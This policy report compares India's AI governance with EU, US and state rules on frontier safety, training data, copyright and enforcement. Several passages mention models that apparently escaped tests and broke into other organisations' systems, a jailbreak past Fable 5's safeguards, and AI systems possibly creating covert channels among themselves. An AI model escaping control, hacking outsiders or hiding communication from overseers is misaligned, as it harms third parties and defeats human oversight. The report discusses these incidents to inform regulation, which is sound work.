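These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, on how to meet them. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that signs the chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model against that limit and files a report with the Commission's AI Office by release. It has two days to make an initial report of a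 serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and longer for most other incidents.

The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Companies that sign have a recognised way to show that they comply with that law, while those that refuse have to persuade the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The code's main weakness is that each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge that limit.

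Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission's main powers apply after release, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or hire experts to do so, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model. Fines for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

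### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The summer's breaches may become the first serious test of these powers. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies.

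The companies could plausibly argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

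EU lawmakers presumably wrote the exemption so that laboratories could experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. This makes sense as long as a failed experiment stays in the laboratory, but a model that breaks into another company's computers has harmed someone before its release. The code of practice covers risk management throughout a model's life, including its development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law it interprets. Companies would find the exemption harder to invoke if they were already selling the same models in the EU when the tests went wrong.

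### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment with each new frontier model.

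California cannot test a model or block its release. But a company that violates its own published framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state thus made binding the promises that several developers had already made voluntarily. India's drafting committee hoped for a similar progression from voluntary to binding commitments.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. The framework must cover the risks of using a model internally, and the developer must regularly send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model escaped from a test and hacked three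 organisations without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped that ban in negotiations with the governor, so neither state can use these laws to keep a dangerous model off the market. The federal campaign against state AI laws could also target both laws.

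### Federal limits on access in 2026

When IT Secretary S. Krishnan remarked in July 2026 that the US was now regulating access to some frontier models, he did not name the limits. Several had appeared in the previous seven weeks:

- On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which introduced the voluntary 30-day review of new models.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
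- By 27 June it had let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).
- On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as reported in Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).
- In July CNBC reported that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the latest models.

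Of these, the 12 June directive best fits Krishnan's word "regulating" because it was a legal order under export controls, which let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It had ended by the time Krishnan spoke, so he may also have meant the newer, less formal arrangement that CNBC described.

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, which is why the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

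The government's reasons are hard to assess. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards, but this does not establish how dangerous those bypasses were.

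Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The EU's procedure comes closer to this than the American one, because the AI Act lists the Commission's powers and developers can challenge its decisions in court. But the Commission has taken months to decide whether to open an investigation, while the Commerce Department cut off two models in an evening, a speed that a government would want if it really had discovered a dangerous model.

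The administration later returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitment is "morally binding", meaning that it carries no legal penalty, but the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

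### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give the government clearer powers over frontier models. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what a developer needs before release:

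| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Form | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting the government's safety standards |

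The MONITOR Act is a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues see it as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law, which would at least let a company find out what it has to prove.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, the stage when the summer's breaches happened. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

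The FRONTIER Act is no longer formally bipartisan. The original July bill had sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but its lead Republican sponsor has not formally joined the revised version. Like the other two proposals, the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Passage is a long way off. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

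### What India asks of frontier developers

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* treat loss of control as a serious risk. The drafting committee warned that advanced AI systems might create covert ways of communicating with one another. Its main remedy is to have a person review or overrule an AI system at critical decision points, before it does harm. Where a system acts too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested automatic safeguards such as circuit breakers, which halt activity when something abnormal happens. It also wanted regular testing, audit trails and reporting procedures in critical sectors.

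One recommendation is to "require" human oversight, especially in critical infrastructure, but only a sector regulator or Parliament could make it binding.

The advice is also mostly for deployers. The operator of an Indian power grid can require an engineer to approve an AI system's actions before they take effect, but it has no influence over a test in San Francisco from which a model could escape and attack the grid.

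#### The AI Safety Institute

The government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It coordinates projects at universities and other partner institutions instead of working as one large laboratory. In his foreword to the Guidelines, IT Secretary Krishnan gives it the tasks of research, drafting standards and safety testing. Its partners have worked on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias, auditing algorithms and removing the influence of specific data from trained models.

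The institute does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of any frontier model. It has no legal power to demand access to these models, so it would depend on developers' cooperation, which other countries have obtained. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spend weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The company's statement mentions no Indian body.

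#### What companies promised at the summit

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Indian and foreign frontier developers made two voluntary commitments. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated data about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve model testing in different languages and cultural settings.

The second promise could improve safety in India. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Marathi if its developer tested the safeguards mainly in English. But neither promise obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model, or even to define one. Companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had promised more. They agreed, among other things, to set limits on severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The Indian hosts concentrated on the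 benefits and distribution of AI, which suits a country that mostly wants to use it.

#### An overseas developer's duties today

A foreign company can release a frontier model in India today without registering it, testing it, filing a safety report or asking permission. After release it has no duty to tell the government about a newly discovered dangerous capability. The duties it does have come from laws that apply regardless of how capable its model is:

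- It must report cyberattacks under CERT-In's six-hour rule, which covers foreign companies that serve users in India.
- If it runs an online service where people make or share synthetic media, it must follow the labelling and removal rules.
- It must comply with consumer protection law, and with the data protection act as its provisions come into force.
- It can face civil or criminal liability for specific harms under general laws.

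General laws are poorly suited to incidents involving the most capable models. India punishes hacking under the Information Technology Act, but the crime requires dishonest or fraudulent intent. If a model escaped from an American company's test and broke into a hospital's computers in Pune, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company had such intent.

The Reserve Bank can reach foreign developers indirectly, because a software company that must give an Indian bank documentation and audit rights may have to get the same from the developer whose model it uses. These checks cover how the model performs in lending, but not whether it can design a weapon.

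Officials see that this leaves a gap. Krishnan said in July that India needed "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", and the government was working on a framework to address frontier risks, according to Prokerala, but its consultation paper is overdue.

### Whether India can leave safety to others

India's inaction has a reasonable defence. Safety work on a model benefits everyone who uses it, so countries gain little by repeating each other's work. If a test required by the EU leads Anthropic to fix a flaw, the company will normally fix it for Indian customers too. India is short of the specialists and computing power needed for frontier testing, and the leading developers are already answerable to the EU and California. On this view, India can use its limited capacity on problems that nobody else will solve, such as caste bias in lending software.

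The argument is strongest for dangers that are the same everywhere. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Europe as in India, and European regulators have strong reason to look for that ability.

It is weaker where India's interests differ. The AI Act deals with systemic risks to the EU, and American security agencies look for threats to the US. Neither the EU nor the US has a duty to check whether a model's safeguards work in Tamil or whether the model can find flaws in the software behind India's payment system. India also cannot see much of the work it relies on. Developers file their full safety reports with the EU's AI Office in confidence, and the US government classifies its cyber tests. California requires publication but lets companies leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details. An Indian official assessing a new model's safety would therefore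 have to rely mostly on the developer's own claims.

Foreign rules can change, too. The EU has already delayed its high-risk duties, and the Trump administration wants to eliminate state AI laws. If Congress weakened SB 53, India would lose some of its protection without having any say. Foreign rules may also miss open-weight models and models that Indian startups build and sell only in India. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's files, and the original developer cannot fix every copy.

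India could reduce this dependence without writing a European-style law. Like India, the UK has no general AI law and relies heavily on American models, but its institute has tested them before release. India has some bargaining power because it is Claude.ai's second-largest market. It could ask developers to give its AI Safety Institute the reports they already prepare for the EU and California, along with notice of serious incidents. This would create very little extra work for companies. The institute would still need secure storage for the reports and staff who can understand them.

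Safety rules would not solve India's dependence on foreign decisions about access. The June directive came from the US government, and no Indian law could have required Anthropic to ignore it. The drafting committee had anticipated this kind of disruption when it listed "geopolitical instability, and regulatory changes" among the systemic risks to the supply of AI.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for less than three weeks, and Indian customers could still use older Claude models, so the damage was probably limited. A broader order would have hurt more. For example, Anthropic says Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for banks and hospitals. Other countries saw the same risk in June. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry,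 and *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that President Macron wanted France and India to work more closely on AI.

Another ban might be worse for foreigners than the first. Americans lost access in June because Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, which gave American businesses a reason to want the order lifted. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls for checking users' nationality. Developers with such controls could cut off users in India without affecting their American customers.

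India's main protection against this is having alternatives. It can fund its own models, buy from several countries and keep copies of open-weight models on Indian servers, where no foreign government can switch them off. But each of these options would also make India less reliant on the developers that the EU and California supervise, so it would have to do more of the safety testing itself.

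## Deciding what data AI developers may train on

If India wants more models of its own, its developers need text, images and records to train them on, and much of this material describes people or belongs to someone. For example, a developer might train a language model on thirty years of articles that a newspaper in Pune has put online. In copying the archive, the developer would collect the names and personal details of thousands of people, which data protection law may cover, and the newspaper's own writing, which copyright protects. India could end up with stricter rules than the US on both data protection and copyright.

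### Consent under India's data protection act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally requires a company to get a person's consent before using her personal data. She must give it freely, for a purpose the company has explained, and be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the Act may cover steps such as collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and training or fine-tuning a model on it. The Act also applies to foreign developers if their processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

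A bank that wants to train a model on its customers' records can ask them for consent, but consent is unworkable for the Pune newspaper archive because the developer would have to trace everyone the newspaper ever mentioned.

Withdrawal is difficult even for the bank. *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* (Kawale and Aryan, 2025) reports industry experts' view that a company could delete such data from its storage without making an already trained model less efficient. But the deleted data would still influence the model. The Indian technology think tank iSPIRT points out in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* that nobody can reliably remove one record's influence without retraining the whole model. The Act doesn't specify whether deleting the files is enough.

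India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows some uses of personal data without consent. Most are on a fixed list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, disasters, court orders and employment, and AI training is not on it. A separate exemption covers research and statistics that meet government standards, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* leave open how far this exemption helps AI developers and whether limiting data to a stated purpose is compatible with modern AI. The second question is a fair one for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list every use in advance.

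#### Data that people have made public

The most important exception for language models is in Section 3, which exempts from the Act personal data that people themselves have "made or caused to be made publicly available", or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. According to IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, this could include parliamentary debates, court records and people's own social media posts.

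The exemption probably lets a developer use a public post in which a woman describes her illness, but probably not a newspaper report of her illness based on a neighbour's account, because she did not publish the information herself and no law required the newspaper to publish it. A dataset scraped from the web contains both kinds of text, usually without any record of who published what and why. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout* (2025) reports that policy experts consider the exemption extremely difficult to apply to such datasets.

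The government has added to the uncertainty by telling Parliament that organisations that scrape public data must still meet the Act's consent duties, as IAPP notes. A minister's answer can't override a statute, but it gives developers reason not to rely too heavily on the exemption.

#### When the duties start

The government notified the rules that put the Act into effect in November 2025, and they start in three stages:

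1. In November 2025, the provisions that establish the Data Protection Board, the enforcement body, took effect.
2. On 13 November 2026, companies could start applying to the Board to become consent managers, according to Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*. A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw their consent.
3. On 13 May 2027, the main duties and the penalties begin.

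In *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026), Rijo reported that the second stage began with the Board accepting applications although the government had not named any Board members. Until May 2027, developers mostly face rules from 2011, which require consent for sensitive information such as health and financial records but not for information that is already public.

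#### What the state may do

According to a summary by the Indian university IIT (BHU), the Act covers government bodies as well as companies, unless the government exempts them. The central government can exempt any state agency by notification, on grounds such as national security and public order. Departments may also reuse data from certain official databases to provide benefits, without asking for new consent, if they follow the standards in the rules.

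Telangana's Samagra Vedika system, which wrongly took away a widow's subsidised rice, linked official records in this way. She needed accurate records and a quick way to correct them, and the Act is weakest on both if the government exempts the agency concerned. Asking for her consent would not have protected her well, because few people can refuse to sign a form they need to get food.

### Personal data in the EU and the US

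The EU's GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so if a developer in Munich copies a public archive, the GDPR covers everyone named in it. But unlike India's data protection Act, it lets a company use personal data without consent if the company has a "legitimate interest", such as developing a product, that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft for public consultation. The Munich developer would have to meet three conditions:

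1. Its interest in training the model is legitimate.
2. It needs the personal data to do so, and could not, for example, use synthetic data instead.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the archive do not take precedence over its own.

Safeguards can help the developer meet the third condition. It could filter out certain kinds of data, and the EDPB suggests skipping websites that clearly oppose scraping. The developer might not have to notify people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

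The EU thus lets a developer justify its use of the archive, while India requires consent unless an exception applies. On paper, India is stricter than the EU about what other people publish about a woman but more lenient about what she publishes herself. The EU also gives extra protection to sensitive data such as health records, whereas India's Act treats all categories alike, as the International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework* points out.

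Enforcement matters at least as much as these differences. Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies for the EU. It said on 4 December 2026 that it had recently been discussing AI agents and the training of related models with several of them (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026), whereas India's Board had nobody to hold such discussions.

The US has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal laws protect medical records, financial records and young children's data, and the FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises. Many states have broader privacy laws, but these largely exempt publicly available information. A developer that copied the Pune archive in Texas would therefore face little legal risk under privacy law. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

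### How DEPA for AI Training works

Developers cannot get hospital and bank records by scraping the web. The government proposes to open up these records through the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. It is a leading example of India's techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design so that the system itself enforces them.

An older version of DEPA already lets people in finance consent to their bank sending their records to a lender. The version for AI training handles records in bulk, with names and other identifiers removed, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

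iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* describes a demonstration in which several parties train a model to find brain tumours on scans. For a startup working with three hospitals, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The hospitals describe their datasets on an exchange platform, without publishing the scans.
2. The startup signs an electronic contract with each hospital. The contract states, in a form that software can enforce, what the startup may use the scans for, which privacy safeguards apply and what it will pay.
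3. A "confidential clean room", which is an isolated computing environment, produces cryptographic proof that nobody has tampered with it.
4. The startup sends its model into the clean room and trains it there. In the words of Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, "the model travels to the data" (webindia123, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). The startup never receives the scans.
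5. During training, the software adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one patient.
6. A ledger records the datasets, signatures, proofs and privacy settings, so that auditors can check what happened.

The fifth step uses differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let M be the training procedure, D the full set of scans, and D′ the same set without one patient. For any group S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy:

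P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much difference one patient can make. If ε is 0.1, including her scan can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If the startup trains on the same scans ten times, the limits can add up to ε = 1, and her scan could then make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. The ledger therefore records how much of this "privacy budget" the hospitals' partners have used. Real systems usually use a slightly looser version of the definition.

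#### The October 2026 handbook

On 30 October 2026 IT Secretary Krishnan launched a handbook on the framework, which MeitY had prepared with iSPIRT. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the handbook sets out the system's main parts and plans pilots in finance and health care, along with a roadmap for cross-border agreements. It also introduces "data collaboratives", through which people could pool their data and bargain as a group over its use. According to the handbook, the framework could be worth $500 billion to India's economy by 2030, but that estimate comes from a promoter of the system, and the pilots are still being planned. iSPIRT calls the handbook a draft for discussion, and it is not binding.

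Critics have asked whether people should have to consent before their records enter the system. iSPIRT replies with an example from Canada, where a stroke registry required hospitals to get each patient's consent. Of the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not consent. A model trained only on patients who consented would have learned very little about the most dangerous strokes.

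The example shows that a consent rule can ruin medical data, and it is a good argument for a research exemption with strong safeguards, but it does not settle what the law requires of the three hospitals. The handbook warns that simple anonymisation won't work, partly because someone might still identify the patients. If they can be identified, the scans may still be personal data when they reach the clean room, and the hospitals would need consent or an exemption. A commercial startup cannot yet be sure that the research exemption covers it.

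The drafting committee also acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that DEPA has little influence over what people do with the model after training. A bank could train a lending model in a secure clean room and still reject people unfairly. The committee therefore wanted audits and sector rules as well.

The software is also unfinished. iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* warns that the reference code "should not be used in production", and the organisation's description of the system lists fine-tuning of large language models as a future feature. Even if the software were finished, DEPA would not protect the newspaper from a developer that scrapes the Pune archive, because that developer never enters a clean room or signs a contract.

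### Copyright and the limits of fair dealing

Indian copyright law lets people copy works without permission for a few purposes, under an exception called fair dealing. The purpose closest to AI training is private or personal use, including research. The drafting committee read this as covering only non-commercial use and excluding research by organisations. On that reading, the exception may not protect a company that copies works to build a commercial chatbot.

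Developers can argue that they need no exception because a model learns statistical patterns and does not republish the articles, but they normally have to copy the articles to train it. The news agency ANI brought the issue to the Delhi High Court in November 2024 by suing OpenAI, and the two experts the court appointed to advise it disagreed about the law.

The committee asked for a "balanced approach" that would protect copyright holders while permitting text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. It left the details to another committee, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade had set up in April 2025.

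#### The proposed compulsory licence

The department's committee went in a different direction. Its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, published in December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence for AI training:

1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, without asking the owner.
2. Owners could not refuse.
3. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would owe a share of its revenue as royalties. Developers that had already trained commercial models on such works would have to pay too.
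4. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and companies could challenge them in court.
5. A new central body would collect the money and distribute it to copyright owners.

The plan has advantages for small companies. A startup would not have to negotiate with thousands of publishers or pay anything before it had income. The Pune newspaper could hardly afford to sue a foreign developer, but under the plan it would get some money without having to.

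The newspaper might not receive much money. Suppose the rate were 1% and a developer earned 10 billion rupees from its model, giving a royalty pool of 100 million rupees. If the newspaper's articles made up a thousandth of the training material and the body divided the pool by volume, the newspaper would receive 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000. This would not compensate it for losing many readers to a chatbot that summarises its reporting, and it could no longer refuse the use of its articles or hold out for a better price. Newspapers might also be uneasy about a government-appointed committee setting part of their income.

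Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the department's committee and dissented. It wanted an exception for text and data mining that owners could opt out of. This is close to the EU's rule and to what the Guidelines had called for.

Parliament would probably have to amend the Copyright Act to create the licence. Pattanaik's September 2026 list of the government's achievements on AI did not include the licence, which suggests it was still a proposal then. Until the licence takes effect, fair dealing and its uncertainties apply.

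### The EU's opt-out

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining. Copyright owners can opt out, and for online works they should do so in a machine-readable form, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a website's files. They can't opt out of mining by universities and other research organisations for scientific purposes.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects copyright holders' opt-outs. This rule helps a large publisher with technical staff much more than a small newspaper that has never heard of it, because a publisher that doesn't opt out is treated as having given permission and receives no payment. An opt-out also comes too late for articles that a developer has already copied.

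The exception may not cover a model's memorisation of the works it is trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, finding that its models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not permit this. If other courts agree, a newspaper might have a claim when a model can reproduce its articles, even if the newspaper never opted out.

### Fair use in American courts

The US has no specific rule on AI training. Courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

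In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on whether they could train on copyrighted books. One found that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse its collection of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, in a settlement that received final approval in July 2026. The other judge ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but warned that copying books to train AI without permission would often be illegal.

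The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The ROSS decision would help the Pune newspaper most against a developer that used its archive to build a rival news service. A general chatbot is harder to classify because it can report the day's news but can also write a poem or repair code. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft should clarify this, but they were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

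### One archive under three systems

For the newspaper, copyright law comes down to the following:

| | May a commercial developer copy the archive? | May the newspaper refuse? | Who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India today | Probably not without permission, but the law is uncertain | Probably | The newspaper, if it sells a licence |
| India under the proposed licence | Yes, with lawful access | No | The newspaper, from the royalty pool, once the model earns revenue |
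| EU | Yes, with lawful access, unless the newspaper has opted out | Yes, by a machine-readable notice | Nobody if it stays silent. If it opts out, it can sell a licence |
| US | Possibly, if a court finds fair use | It can block access or set contract terms, but it cannot forbid fair use | The newspaper, if it sells a licence or wins in court |

India's proposal would give the newspaper less control than it has in the EU, but a better chance of being paid if it does nothing. The proposal would be stricter than American law for developers whose copying counts as fair use, because they owe nothing in the US. A developer that now pays for licences to avoid lawsuits might prefer the Indian scheme if the rate were low enough.

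Where the copying happens also matters, because copyright law generally applies country by country. A developer could copy the archive in the US, claim fair use there, and sell the finished model in India. EU lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's preamble that developers selling models in the EU should respect its opt-outs wherever they train. India could similarly demand royalties as a condition of selling there, but it would have to work out what foreign models were trained on, and few developers publish enough detail for a collecting body to check.

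## Enforcing the rules and compensating people who are harmed

India has no AI regulator. Since April 2026, a group of ministers and officials has been responsible for coordinating policy across the ministries and sector regulators that enforce existing laws. People harmed by an AI system usually have to seek compensation separately.

### The group that coordinates India's AI policy

The committee behind the *India AI Governance Guidelines* wanted a small, permanent body to coordinate AI policy across the government. On 13 April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for this purpose. The ministry's order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), departs from the committee's proposal in several ways:

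| | The committee's proposal | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The government's principal scientific adviser | The electronics and IT minister |
| Ministries and advisers | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms, NITI Aayog | MeitY, science, telecoms, economic affairs, NITI Aayog, the scientific and economic advisers, the National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities and others | None |
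| Tasks | Coordinating policy, studying risks and legal gaps, holding firms to local law | The same, plus a ten-year plan for deploying AI and studies of its effect on jobs |

AIGEG's economic tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether India has the data, skills, laws and capacity for labour adjustment. These categories measure readiness more than danger. A bank could have plenty of data and skilled staff for a scoring model that treats one caste unfairly, and AIGEG might still class the model as ready to deploy.

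MeitY created AIGEG through an office memorandum, which is an internal government order. The group therefore has no statutory power to fine a company, demand its documents or order it to stop. In 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had recommended an independent statutory authority for AI and data, and legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people, according to the legal directory Legal 500.

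A second order, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), set up a committee to advise AIGEG. Its members are MeitY's secretary, two academics and representatives of three industry bodies. The drafting committee had suggested a wider range, including experts in law and national security. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), AIGEG sets the direction and the experts explain the technical and policy issues. But MeitY's secretary chairs the expert committee and also sits on AIGEG, so he will both give and receive advice. Neither body has a member from a consumer or civil rights organisation.

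### The regulators outside the group

Nadkarni observed in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the absence of sector regulators from the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) prompted public discussion about how comprehensive the new arrangement was. The government answers in IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* that regulators keep their roles in their own sectors while AIGEG coordinates policy.

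There is a reasonable case for leaving regulators out of AIGEG. They should be able to act against companies that a minister favours, and the group's chair is responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. The secretaries for telecoms and economic affairs can also pass information between the group and the regulators closest to their departments.

The people who can enforce AI rules are absent when AIGEG discusses them. TRAI published draft AI rules in October 2026 and the Reserve Bank issued its guidance on models in December, and the two regulators sort AI systems by risk in different ways. A company that runs both a phone network and a bank may have to classify the same fraud-detection software twice. AIGEG could ask the regulators to agree on common categories, but it can't require them to.

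The gap would matter more if AIGEG shaped a new law. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India. The regulators would probably have to enforce much of it, and they know which existing duties companies ignore and which investigations they lack the staff for.

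### From sutras to telecom rules

TRAI's draft guidelines of 30 October 2026 show how a sector regulator can turn the sutras into duties. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reported that TRAI wanted to apply the national Guidelines consistently in telecoms.

Suppose a phone company wants to use AI to detect scam callers. According to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), it would have to:

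1. Adopt an AI policy with its board's approval, and class the system as high, medium or low risk.
2. Validate the system and assess its impact before using or modifying it.
3. Get a designated officer's approval.
4. Arrange human oversight, and set up an AI committee under a senior executive.
5. Record and investigate every AI incident, and report those of critical or high severity to TRAI.
6. Keep a separate database of harm to users and how the company resolved it.

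Human oversight comes from the "People First" sutra, and the officer's approval from "Accountability". Kumar (2026) writes in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* that companies would also have to check that a system produces fair results, which reflects "Fairness and Equity". He suggests that a system managing network traffic could count as high-risk because a mistake could cut off service to an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might fall into a lower category.

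Suppose the system wrongly blocks the number of a clinic in Nagpur. The phone company could not blame the software's seller, because TRAI wants operators to be "directly answerable" for AI they buy, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had warned in September that software could flag legitimate callers as harmful. He asked whether companies could quickly override such mistakes, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

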